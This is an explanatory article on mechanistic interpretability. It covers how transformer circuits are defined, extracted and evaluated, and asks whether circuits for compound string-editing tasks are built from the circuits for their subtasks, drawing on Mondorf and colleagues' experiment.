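# Whether circuits for compositional tasks are assembled from subtask circuits

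## What is a circuit, and how is one found?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of the field's work concerns circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's components that can reproduce the network's behaviour on one task, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, when researchers switch off everything else. Many tasks consist of simpler ones. For example, reversing a string and then doubling its last letter takes two operations, each of which is also a task on its own. Researchers have begun to extract circuits for such compound tasks and for their subtasks, to find out whether the larger circuits are made up of the smaller ones. Their findings depend a good deal on how they define a circuit and how they extract it.

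### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this research studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and passes through a series of layers, which contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the last word of a sentence can copy information from the vector at the first. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, a type of small feed-forward network) transform the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used in much of the early circuit work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

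Every component reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of layer $\ell$ on the stream $h$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling steps. Since layers only ever add, the vector at any depth equals the starting encoding plus the sum of everything that components have written so far. A researcher can therefore pick out one component's contribution as one term of a sum, and change that term alone. Addition also means that a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. There is a possible connection, or edge, from each component to every later one.

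### Circuits as masks

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, with components as nodes and flows of information as edges. A circuit can be written more simply as a mask, a list of zeros and ones. If the components are numbered from 1 to $N$, then $m_i = 1$ when component $i$ belongs to the circuit and $m_i = 0$ when it does not. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) uses this form, which makes circuits easy to compare and combine. For example, the union of two circuits is the mask with a one wherever either circuit has a one.

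The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model completes with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The circuit they found for it contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a group called Name Mover Heads copies the remaining name to the output.

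To run a circuit on its own, a researcher has to put something in place of the components outside it, because later components still need numbers to work on. This replacement is called ablation. If $z_i$ is the activation of component $i$ (the numbers it outputs) on the current input, and $\tilde z_i$ is the replacement value, the masked network uses

$$m_i z_i + (1 - m_i)\,\tilde z_i .$$

The simplest choice of $\tilde z_i$ is zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary. A component may output roughly the same non-zero vector on every input, and later components may rely on that vector as a fixed offset, so zeroing it can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the task. They also found that zeroing gave noisy results. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps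 whatever is constant.

That makes the choice of reference set part of the experimental design. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the fact that a name is duplicated, which is half of the solution. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) argues more generally that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation.

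Some studies insert the activation from another, slightly altered input instead of a constant, which Miller and colleagues call resample ablation. Others tune the constant. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the best constant for the selected circuit, so the constant changes with the circuit.

With zero or mean ablation, the excluded components contribute the same fixed amount whatever the input. The researcher is therefore testing the chosen components plus a set of constants, and the constants may account for some of the circuit's performance. For example, a researcher might study a model that can perform many string operations, and take averages over prompts that all call for reversal. A component whose activation encodes "the operation is reversal" has nearly the same value on all of these prompts, so its average encodes reversal too. The mask can leave that component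 out without hurting performance on reversal prompts. If the researcher then runs the circuit on a prompt that calls for copying, with the same constants, the excluded component still supplies the signal for reversal.

### Faithfulness, minimality, completeness

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, and later work has mostly kept them.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's output on the task. The IOI study measured the logit difference, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. The full model averaged 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the model's performance. Other studies count correct answers or compare the circuit's and the model's probability distributions over the next token, usually by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is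 from another.

Faithfulness alone is too easy a test, since the whole network passes it perfectly. Minimality requires that the circuit contain nothing irrelevant to the task. Mondorf and colleagues define it by size, preferring the candidate circuit whose mask has the fewest 1s. Under the original, looser criterion, a component belongs in the circuit if removing it makes a real difference after some other components have been removed.

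These two versions differ when a network has a backup. In a toy network, components $A$ and $B$ each compute the answer, and a later component $D$ outputs it if it receives it from either one. The circuits $\{A, D\}$ and $\{B, D\}$ are both faithful. A search for the smallest mask will return only one of them, although the network contains both. Under the looser criterion, $\{A, B, D\}$ also counts as minimal, because $B$ matters once $A$ is removed.

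Completeness is the criterion that $\{A, D\}$ fails. A complete circuit includes every component that the model uses for the task, backups included. Formally, write $F$ for performance on the task, $M$ for the full model and $C$ for the circuit. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the quantity

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, meaning that the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. In the toy network, let $K = \{A\}$. The circuit loses the answer, while the model still produces it through $B$.

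Real networks behave like this. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads to their circuit. But a step-by-step search for the most damaging $K$ found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was still incomplete. Nobody can check every subset of a circuit that size. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a test that takes less computation, which is to cut the circuit out of the model and see whether performance collapses. They also generalise the toy example by describing connections as AND, OR and additive gates, and prove that the smallest maximally faithful circuit needs only one branch of each OR gate. The choice of branch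 is arbitrary, so two equally faithful circuits for the same task may differ there.

### Scoring components by patching

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) contrasts this approach with automated circuit discovery. In the manual approach, researchers also work out what each component does. Automated methods score the parts of a network, keep a sparse subset and check its faithfulness.

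Most scoring methods build on activation patching. The researcher prepares a clean prompt and a corrupted one, similar in form but with a different answer, and runs the model on both. The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt again, but overwrites one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. The more this changes the output, the more that component matters.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) turned this into an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and moves backwards through the network. At each component it patches the incoming edges one by one, and deletes an edge if patching it raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold $\tau$. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17, ACDC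 kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier manual work had already identified all 68.

Every test in ACDC needs its own run of the model, which becomes prohibitive for large networks. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the test with a linear estimate. If $e$ is the activation passing along an edge and $L$ the performance measure, the estimated effect of patching is

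$$(e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}} .$$

The researcher can compute this number for all edges at once with two forward runs and one backward pass, and then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. This method, called edge attribution patching, gives rough estimates. On one task they correlated only weakly with true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and overstated them by about a factor of two. The method still recovered the circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input.

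All of these scores handle backups poorly. In the toy network, patching $A$ alone changes nothing because $B$ still works, and vice versa, so a method that scores each edge against the intact network will rate both as useless. ACDC does a little better because once it has deleted $A$'s edge, $B$'s edge matters and is kept. Chen and colleagues show that patching in the opposite direction, clean activations into a corrupted run, recovers both branches of an OR but can miss parts of an AND, and they combine the two directions.

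### Learning a mask

The second family of methods treats the search as an optimisation problem. The model's weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts only the mask, to minimise

$$\text{(difference between circuit output and model output)} + \lambda \cdot \text{(size of the mask)} .$$

$\lambda$ sets the penalty for each extra component. Gradient descent cannot work on entries that are strictly 0 or 1, so during training each entry can take any value from 0 to 1, and the network blends the real activation with its replacement in that proportion. At the end, the researcher rounds every entry to 0 or 1. Methods differ in how they push entries towards 0 or 1 during training; Mondorf and colleagues use a sigmoid function that grows steadily steeper.

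Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, applied the idea to edges, using a target sparsity instead of a fixed penalty. On a varied version of the IOI task, their circuits matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. They also tested the method on two small transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from known programs, so the correct circuits were known, and it recovered both exactly.

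Learning a mask has the advantage of evaluating components together, whereas patching scores each one against a fixed background. But Barez and colleagues caution that training the mask introduces randomness and sensitivity to settings such as the learning rate. The size penalty also favours discarding backup components. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee completeness.

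### What kind of object comes out

Circuits from different studies are often different kinds of things. A mask can cover heads, edges, neurons or weights, and a zero in the mask means something different in each case.

| Unit of the mask | What a zero removes | Example | Number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | A head's whole output | Wang and colleagues | 144 in GPT-2 small |
| Heads and MLP blocks | The whole output of a head or block | Li and Subramani | 234 to 1,188, depending on the model |
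| Edges | What one component passes to one later component | Conmy and colleagues; Bhaskar and colleagues | About 32,000 in GPT-2 small; 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B |
| Neurons or single activations | One number inside or at the output of a component | Mondorf and colleagues; Li and Subramani | 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons in the models of Li and Subramani |
| Weights | One learned parameter | DiscoGP, a mask-learning method | As many as the mask covers parameters |

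Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) appears twice because they extracted circuits at both levels. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes that DiscoGP can prune edges and weights together.

What counts as overlap between two circuits depends on the unit they are built from. If two tasks use different neurons in the same MLP block, their circuits overlap when the units are heads and blocks, but not when the units within that block are neurons. Two tasks can also use exactly the same heads but connect them differently, a difference that shows up in a mask over edges but not in a mask over heads. A mask over weights can also change the function a component computes, by removing only some of its weights.

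### One task at a time

Each of these procedures takes a dataset for a single task and looks for a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on it, using a score or loss that doesn't depend on any other task. Mondorf and colleagues observe that most studies only identify circuits for isolated tasks. Li and Subramani make a related criticism that the usual tests can show a set of components to be necessary and sufficient for a task even when it isn't specific to that task, because the model needs those components for everything.

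*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the IOI circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and compared it with how the model answers questions about coloured objects. Part of the circuit had seemed specific to indirect objects when only the IOI data was available, with no reason to prefer a broader description. The comparison showed that this part carries out a more general procedure for copying one item from a list of options.

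The ambiguity is worse for compound tasks. Suppose a researcher extracts a perfectly faithful circuit for reversing a string and then doubling its last letter. The circuit would be equally faithful whether the network runs its reversal components and passes the result to its doubling components, or has learned the combination as one operation, with components that serve neither subtask alone.

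## What would count as a compound circuit being assembled from subtask circuits?

To tell these two possibilities apart, researchers need a more exact definition of assembling one circuit from others. Let $A$ and $B$ be the circuits for two subtasks, and $C$ the circuit for the compound task. "$C$ is made up of $A$ and $B$" can mean three different things, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one for evidence for another.

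Containment is the claim that every component of $C$ lies in the union of $A$ and $B$. It concerns only membership, so a researcher can check it by comparing masks.

Functional reuse is the claim that a subtask's circuit computes the same function inside the compound task as it does alone. Suppose the task is to reverse "abc" and then double the last letter, which gives "cbaa". The components that double the last letter in the standalone subtask would have to do the same to "cba", a string that appears nowhere in the prompt.

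Recombination is the claim that joining $A$ and $B$ yields a circuit that performs the compound task. In a stronger version, the joined circuit also predicts how the full model performs the task, including where it makes mistakes.

### Kinds of compound task

The requirements for these claims depend on how the task combines its subtasks. The string example is a chain, $g(f(x))$, where $f$ reverses the string and $g$ doubles the last letter of the result. The intermediate value is $f(x)$, here "cba". In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) study many such chains, such as going from a book to its author to the author's birth year, or adding 10 to a number and doubling the sum. Some chains have more than one possible intermediate value. To get from an English word to the Spanish for its opposite, a model could find the English opposite and then translate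 it, or translate the word and then find the opposite. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore look for traces of $g(x)$ as well as $f(x)$.

In a conjunction, two rules apply to the same input. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained image models to pick the odd one out of four pictures. Three of the pictures showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A model can check each of "inside" and "touching" without the other's result, so both circuits can work in the same layers. The model still has to combine the two results, possibly with a component that neither subtask needs on its own.

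Nested operators take the outputs of other operators as arguments, to any depth. In the string grammar that Mondorf and colleagues use, the operator `remove_first` takes two strings and drops the first. In the prompt `remove_first remove_first A1 , B1 , B1 A1`, the inner operator drops "A1" and leaves "B1", and the outer one drops that "B1" and leaves "B1 A1". Mondorf and colleagues include prompts like this in their data for the single operation, so even their subtasks involve some composition. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, nest proof rules. Their models write steps in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. To prove "($p$ and $q$) or $r$" from proofs of $p$ and $q$, a model must build a proof of "$p$ and $q$" and pass it to the rule for "or".

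### Measuring containment

Mondorf and colleagues use two measures of the overlap between circuits:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \mathrm{IoM} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)} .$$

Intersection over union (IoU) equals 1 only if the two circuits are identical, whereas intersection over minimum (IoM) equals 1 whenever the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes IoM as a measure of "subsetness".

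Sheng and Fu introduced a measure aimed at compound tasks, the bridge fraction:

$$\frac{|C \setminus (A \cup B)|}{|C|} .$$

The numerator is the number of bridge nodes, the components of the compound circuit that lie in neither subtask circuit. A bridge fraction of 0 means that every component of the compound circuit lies in at least one subtask circuit. For a task with more than two subtasks, the union includes all of their circuits.

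Suppose a network has 1,000 components. $A$ has 100 of them and $B$ has 120, with 40 in common, so their union has 180. $C$ has 200, of which 150 lie in the union and 50 are bridge nodes.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| IoU of $A$ and $B$ | 40 / 180 | 0.22 |
| IoM of $A$ and $B$ | 40 / 100 | 0.40 |
| Bridge fraction of $C$ | 50 / 200 | 0.25 |
| IoU of $C$ with the union | 150 / (200 + 180 − 150) | 0.65 |
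| IoM of $C$ with the union | 150 / 180 | 0.83 |

These values mean little without a baseline. The union makes up 18% of the network, so if $C$ were a random set of 200 components, about $200 \times 180 / 1000 = 36$ of them would fall in the union. The actual figure of 150 is about four times as high, so $C$ is clearly related to the subtask circuits, although a quarter of it lies outside them.

The bridge fraction of 0.25 in the example would be unimpressive if $A$ and $B$ together covered 900 of the 1,000 components, because a random $C$ would then have a lower one, about 0.10. The bridge fraction also depends on the size of $C$. If $C$ has 200 components and the union of $A$ and $B$ has 180, at least 20 components of $C$ must lie outside the union, so the bridge fraction is at least 0.10. A researcher who penalises size less when extracting $C$ may get a larger circuit with a higher bridge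 fraction from the same network.

The figure of 36 is also based on the assumption that every component is equally likely to end up in a circuit. Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks made up about 4% of the components in one model but as much as 41% of a circuit. If 30 of the 1,000 components belonged to the circuit for every task, the overlap expected by chance would rise from 36 to about 56.

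IoU and the bridge fraction can also disagree. Suppose $C$ had only 20 components, all in the union. The bridge fraction would be 0, but the IoU with the union would be just 0.11, because subtask components missing from $C$ lower the IoU. The bridge fraction is therefore the better measure of containment.

### Testing for reuse

None of these measures can establish functional reuse, because they compare which components two circuits share, not what those components compute. In a chain, a researcher can test for reuse by running the model on a compound prompt, replacing the intermediate value $f(x)$ with another value $z'$, and checking whether the output changes to $g(z')$. If it does, some part of the network is applying $g$ to the intermediate value. The researcher then needs to show that this part is $B$, for example by ablating $B$ and checking that the output no longer changes to $g(z')$.

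A conjunction has no such value to replace, so Lepori and colleagues use a different test. They call a network structurally compositional if it breaks the compound task into subroutines and implements each in its own subnetwork. One subnetwork should then be able to detect whether one shape is inside another, but not whether the two touch. Removing it should harm the first ability and leave the second largely intact. If the network has instead learned a single template for "inside and touching", no such subnetwork should exist, and removing any part should harm both abilities equally.

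Csordás and colleagues point out that composition and reuse can occur separately. For example, a network may solve a task by composing modules but still hold two copies of the same module. When they trained networks to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$ from separate inputs, the networks used largely separate weights for the two sums. Reuse therefore requires that the same components perform the same function in both places.

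Reusing a subtask circuit would have practical advantages. In a network that computes both $a \times b$ and $(c+d) \times e$, the first operand of the multiplication comes from the input in the first case and from the adder in the second. Csordás and colleagues argue that if one multiplier handles both, it receives more training and can multiply a wider range of numbers than if it were trained on $a \times b$ alone.

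### What chaining requires

The researcher extracted $g$'s circuit on prompts that stated its input value, but in a chain the network has to compute that value. For the same circuit to work in the chain, the network must represent the value in a format the circuit can read and must compute it before the circuit uses it.

When the prompt contains the value $z$, its token starts out with the usual encoding, which one can call $e_z$. When $f$'s circuit computes $z$, it writes some other vector $o_z$ into the residual stream. In the simplest case, $g$'s components read the stream through a matrix $W$, and they can do their usual work if

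$$W o_z \approx W e_z \quad \text{for every } z .$$

The two vectors can differ, as long as $W$ removes the difference. They must also be at a token position where $g$'s components can read them. If the condition fails, $g$'s circuit works only if another component first converts $o_z$ into a usable form.

The small transformer in *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) meets the condition. It was trained to add numbers modulo 59, where each operand is either a number or a variable assigned a value earlier in the prompt. When an operand is a variable, attention fetches its value, and the vector that reaches the final MLP is almost the same as if the prompt had given the number directly. Csordás and colleagues suspect that standard networks often fail to learn this kind of routing because the weights that carry a value from one place to another also transform it.

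The order matters because a transformer runs through its layers once, in sequence, for each token it produces. $f$'s circuit must finish computing the intermediate value before $g$'s circuit reads it, so $g$'s circuit must sit in later layers than $f$'s, except that an attention head can feed the MLP block of its own layer. For example, to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model must retrieve "John Lennon" in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up his spouse. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) notes that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, the two facts would be in the right order half the time. The right order is not sufficient, though, because when the researchers trained a model so that the first fact was always in an earlier layer than the second, it still could not combine invented facts.

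Evidence from pretrained models is mixed. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) attributes some failures to a first step that finishes too late. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that the final answer can become readable in an earlier layer than the intermediate value.

Only the part of $A$ that computes the intermediate value has to come before the part of $B$ that processes it. To perform $f$ alone, $A$ must also include components that turn the result into an output token, often in the last layers, and to perform $g$ alone, $B$ must include components that read its input from the prompt. The compound task doesn't need $A$'s output components, and they are harmful if they make the model print $f(x)$ as its answer. A chain that reuses both subtasks perfectly may therefore leave out much of the union, which lowers its IoU with the union without adding any bridge nodes.

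Order is a harder problem when an operator is nested inside itself. Components in layers 3 to 5 cannot take their own output as input, because the computation has already reached layer 6. To apply `remove_first` twice within one pass, a network needs a second copy of the operator in later layers or must handle both applications at once. It can also spread the work over several output tokens, running a new pass for each. If it keeps a second copy, a researcher will find the same function in different components, and the copy will show up as bridge nodes unless the subtask circuit includes it.

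### How the claims come apart

Each of the three claims can hold while the other two fail, as a few invented networks show.

Containment can hold when the other criteria fail. Suppose an MLP block has three separate groups of neurons. One computes $f$, one computes $g$, and the third holds a memorised table of answers to the compound task. A researcher who treats whole blocks as components will find this block in $A$, $B$ and $C$. Now suppose that $A$ also contains a component $P$, which writes $f(x)$ to the output as the answer, and that on compound prompts a component $Q$ outside both subtask circuits cancels $P$. Because $P$ and $Q$ cancel, $C$ can leave both out. It therefore consists of the block alone and has a bridge fraction of 0. But the answer comes from the table, so the network reuses neither subtask. The union also fails, because it contains $P$ without $Q$, and $P$ can override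 the right answer.

Reuse can hold alone when $f$'s circuit writes its result in a form that $g$'s circuit can't read, and a converter $T$ translates between them. On compound prompts, both circuits compute exactly what they compute separately. Neither subtask needs $T$, so it belongs to neither $A$ nor $B$. If $C$ consisted of all 180 components of the union in the earlier example plus $T$, its bridge fraction would be 1/181, or less than 0.01, yet the union alone could not do the task. The bridge fraction therefore doesn't measure how much the bridge nodes matter. Sheng and Fu found bridge nodes whose removal harmed compound tasks and largely spared the subtasks. Removing a converter would have this effect, but so would removing components that had learned the combination as a single operation.

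A network could satisfy recombination alone if it has memorised the compound task in components outside $A$ and $B$, and these components also block the path from $f$'s circuit to $g$'s. In the intact model, $g$'s circuit never receives the intermediate value, and the bridge fraction is 1. If a researcher joins $A$ and $B$ and ablates everything else, the block disappears and the union performs the task in two steps. The network therefore contains the parts for a two-step solution, but the intact model solves the task in another way. Comparing the union's errors with the intact model's might reveal the difference, so the stronger version of recombination is worth testing.

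Published results on recombination raise the same difficulty. Mondorf and colleagues report that the union of their circuits for repeating and reversing a string can double the string's last letter 78% of the time, although doubling is not an obvious combination of the other two operations. In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) joined 39 circuits for single speech sounds into a system that transcribes syllables. This result concerns what people can build from circuits. It does not test whether a syllable circuit in the original model would contain the single-sound circuits, because they did not extract one.

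A union also needs a baseline, since a large enough part of any network will perform many tasks. Sheng and Fu compare the union of the right subtask circuits with a union of unrelated ones, and with random sets of components of the same size from the same layers. With mean ablation, the result also depends on which subtask's average activations replace those of the components outside the union. Mondorf and colleagues use the averages for the first circuit named in the union, so $A \cup B$ and $B \cup A$ contain the same components but can behave differently.

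### Parts and siblings

The three claims concern a task and its parts, but much of the evidence on shared components comes from tasks that merely resemble each other, such as reversing a string and swapping its first and last letters. Neither is a step in the other, so no intermediate value passes between them. If their circuits overlap, the network may be using the same components to copy letters, for example, but this doesn't show that it can feed the result of one operation into another. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, reported an early case of such overlap, in which the circuits for indirect objects and coloured objects shared 25 of 32 attention heads (78%).

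Whether two tasks are siblings or part and whole can depend on how they are described. Repeating a string amounts to copying it twice, so one can regard copying as a step in repeating. But a network might carry out both through some third operation, which would make them siblings in its circuits. If a researcher finds no reuse under one description of a task, the network may still reuse parts that correspond to another description.

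The string operations that Mondorf and colleagues studied include pairs of both kinds. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlap with each other more than most pairs of circuits do, but they perform poorly on each other's tasks.

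## What did the string-editing experiment find?

Mondorf and colleagues found the overlap between the reversing, swapping and shifting circuits in a single network. They had trained it on long combinations of ten string operations, so it is a natural place to look for compound circuits built from simpler ones. They extracted a circuit for each operation and then joined some of the circuits in pairs.

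### Ten operations on strings

The operations come from PCFG SET, an artificial translation task that Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Compositionality decomposed*, a study of whether neural networks learn to recombine known parts. Each input is an instruction, such as `echo remove_first D K , E F`, and the correct output is the result of carrying it out, here "E F F". A probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules each with a probability, generates the instructions. Six of the operations take one string, and four take two strings separated by a comma.

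| Operation | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|
| copy | `copy A B C D` | A B C D |
| echo | `echo A B C D` | A B C D D |
| repeat | `repeat A B C D` | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | `reverse A B C D` | D C B A |
| swap | `swap A B C D` | D B C A |
| shift | `shift A B C D` | B C D A |
| append | `append A B , C D E` | A B C D E |
| prepend | `prepend A B , C D E` | C D E A B |
| remove_first | `remove_first A B , C D E` | C D E |
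| remove_second | `remove_second A B , C D E` | A B |

Hupkes and colleagues tuned the rule probabilities so that the instructions had about the same lengths and depths of nesting as English sentences. The dataset has around 100,000 instructions, which contain five operations on average and at most 35. Each string in the instructions has at most five symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 520, and no string appears twice, so a network gains little by memorising answers.

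Mondorf and colleagues trained an encoder-decoder transformer on about 83,000 of these instructions. The encoder reads the whole instruction, and the decoder writes the output one token at a time. The decoder uses self-attention to draw on the output so far and cross-attention to draw on information from the encoder. The network has six layers each in the encoder and decoder, and about 58 million parameters in total. It got 87.8% of the test instructions entirely right, slightly below the 92% that Hupkes and colleagues reached with a similar network. On instructions that use only one kind of operation, its accuracy was at least 94% for eight of the ten operations, but 85% for append and 83% for prepend.

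### Training the masks

For each operation, the researchers generated 20,000 instructions using only that operation, 16,000 for training the mask and 4,000 for testing it. An instruction can apply its operation more than once, so the data for reverse can include `reverse reverse A B C`, whose answer is "A B C". For some of the reverse data, the correct output may therefore be an unchanged copy of the input string.

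The mask covers the individual numbers that attention modules and MLP blocks output. The network has 30 of these modules, 12 in the encoder and 18 in the decoder, and each outputs 512 numbers at every token position. Each mask entry applies to one of a module's 512 outputs at all positions, so the mask has 15,360 entries.

Mondorf and colleagues call their method activation pruning through continuous sparsification. It gives each activation $i$ an adjustable number $s_i$ and sets the mask entry to

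$$m_i = \sigma(\beta s_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s_i}} .$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\beta$ controls how steeply it rises. In most of the final runs, every $s_i$ started at 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, this gives a mask entry of 0.51, which gradient descent can push either way. The researchers raised $\beta$ after each pass through the data, up to a maximum of 200 in most runs. At $\beta = 200$, an $s_i$ of 0.05 gives 0.99995 and an $s_i$ of −0.05 gives 0.00005. The final rounding, which keeps every activation with a positive $s_i$, therefore changes the mask little.

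Gradient descent adjusts the numbers $s_i$ to minimise

$$\mathrm{CE}(\text{full model's output},\ \text{circuit's output}) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\beta s_i) .$$

CE is the cross-entropy between the two probability distributions over output tokens. It differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity that depends on the full model, so the same mask minimises both. The second term is the usual size penalty. The target is the model's output, not the correct answer, so a good circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes.

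When Mondorf and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$, the copy circuit grew from 2% of the network's activations to 30%, and its faithfulness rose from 0.23 to 0.999. They settled on $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ for the operations that take one string and $10^{-5}$ for those that take two.

They also tested the method on compiled networks, as Bhaskar and colleagues had done. They wrote programs for copy, echo, reverse and swap on strings of four symbols, turned each into a small transformer with Tracr, and found that the masks recovered the compiled circuits. The echo program was right only 42% of the time, and its circuit reproduced that behaviour. But each compiled network performs only one operation, so this test doesn't cover the harder case in which ten operations share one network.

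Five runs for prepend with different random seeds produced identical masks, so random variation in training doesn't seem to be a problem. The choice between backup components could still be arbitrary, because the method could make the same arbitrary choice every time.

### What each circuit can do

To compare circuits across tasks, the researchers measured faithfulness as 1 minus a normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. The score is 1 when the circuit and the full model give identical distributions over the next token, and 0 when the distributions do not overlap. With mean ablation, the circuits for the six one-string operations scored 0.94 to 0.96 on their own tasks, and the circuits for the other four operations scored 0.90 to 0.99.

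Accuracy is a stricter measure because every output token must be correct. The researchers ran each of the six one-string circuits on all six tasks, always using the average activations from the circuit's own task as replacement values.

| Circuit | copy | echo | repeat | reverse | swap | shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | 99% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% | 1% |
| echo | 83% | 93% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
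| repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| swap | 65% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% | 7% |
| shift | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The echo, repeat and swap circuits can copy, but the copy circuit cannot echo or repeat, and it rarely swaps correctly. One would expect this asymmetry if the network used copying as a step in the other operations. A circuit that copies a string and then adds to it contains the components needed for copying, while the copy circuit does not need the components that do the adding. Mondorf and colleagues give a similar explanation, that copying is either a large part of these operations or something their circuits can also do. They find it interesting that the copy circuit can't repeat, since applying copy twice in succession would be enough.

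Faithfulness averaged over all tokens makes the circuits look more versatile than they are. The copy circuit scores 0.64 on swap, but the two operations give the same output except at the first and last symbols. When the researchers counted only the tokens where the correct outputs differ, the score fell to 0.01. The circuit still copies when the instruction is to swap. Its 16% accuracy on swap probably comes from instructions such as `swap swap A B C D`, where the second swap undoes the first and copying gives the right answer.

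The echo circuit, by contrast, scores 0.91 on copy instructions at the tokens where the copy and echo outputs differ, so it usually stops without doubling the last symbol. Its components must therefore respond to the word `copy`, although they were selected on echo instructions alone. So the echo circuit contains a copying procedure that can run without the echo, at least when everything outside the circuit is replaced with its average over echo instructions.

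The evidence that other operations contain copying depends on mean ablation. When Mondorf and colleagues repeated the experiment with zeros instead of averages as replacement values, the echo, repeat and swap circuits copied correctly only 1% of the time. These circuits are worse in general, and the repeat and swap circuits were only 23% and 25% accurate on their own tasks. But the echo circuit still got 76% of echo instructions right, so its failure to copy can't be explained simply by the circuit being broken.

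Of the circuits for operations that take two strings, the prepend circuit is the most versatile. It gets 73% on its own task, 64% on append, 41% on remove_first and 88% on remove_second. The append circuit is nearly as large, but it gets 75% on append and 3% or less on the others. The remove_first circuit gets 55% on remove_second, while the remove_second circuit gets 0% on remove_first.

### Sizes and overlaps

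The circuits range in size from 13% of the network's activations for copy to 39% for prepend. The echo circuit contains 15%, the swap, shift, reverse and remove_second circuits 16% each, repeat 20%, remove_first 28% and append 34%. Mondorf and colleagues take this to suggest that more complex operations use more of the network. For example, the model may only need to copy until it reaches the comma to carry out remove_second, whereas remove_first probably requires more processing.

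But the penalty $\lambda$ was ten times smaller for the two-string operations, and a smaller penalty alone produces larger circuits. When the researchers used the smaller penalty on repeat, its circuit grew from 20% to 32%, almost as large as the one for append. Complexity may explain some of the difference, but the sizes of one-string and two-string circuits are not directly comparable.

The copy circuit is concentrated in modules that suit the task. In the decoder, it keeps 17% to 42% of each cross-attention module, which brings in the string from the encoder, but in the last four layers it keeps at most 3% of any self-attention module or MLP block. The other one-string circuits are concentrated in the same modules, so some overlap would arise for that reason alone.

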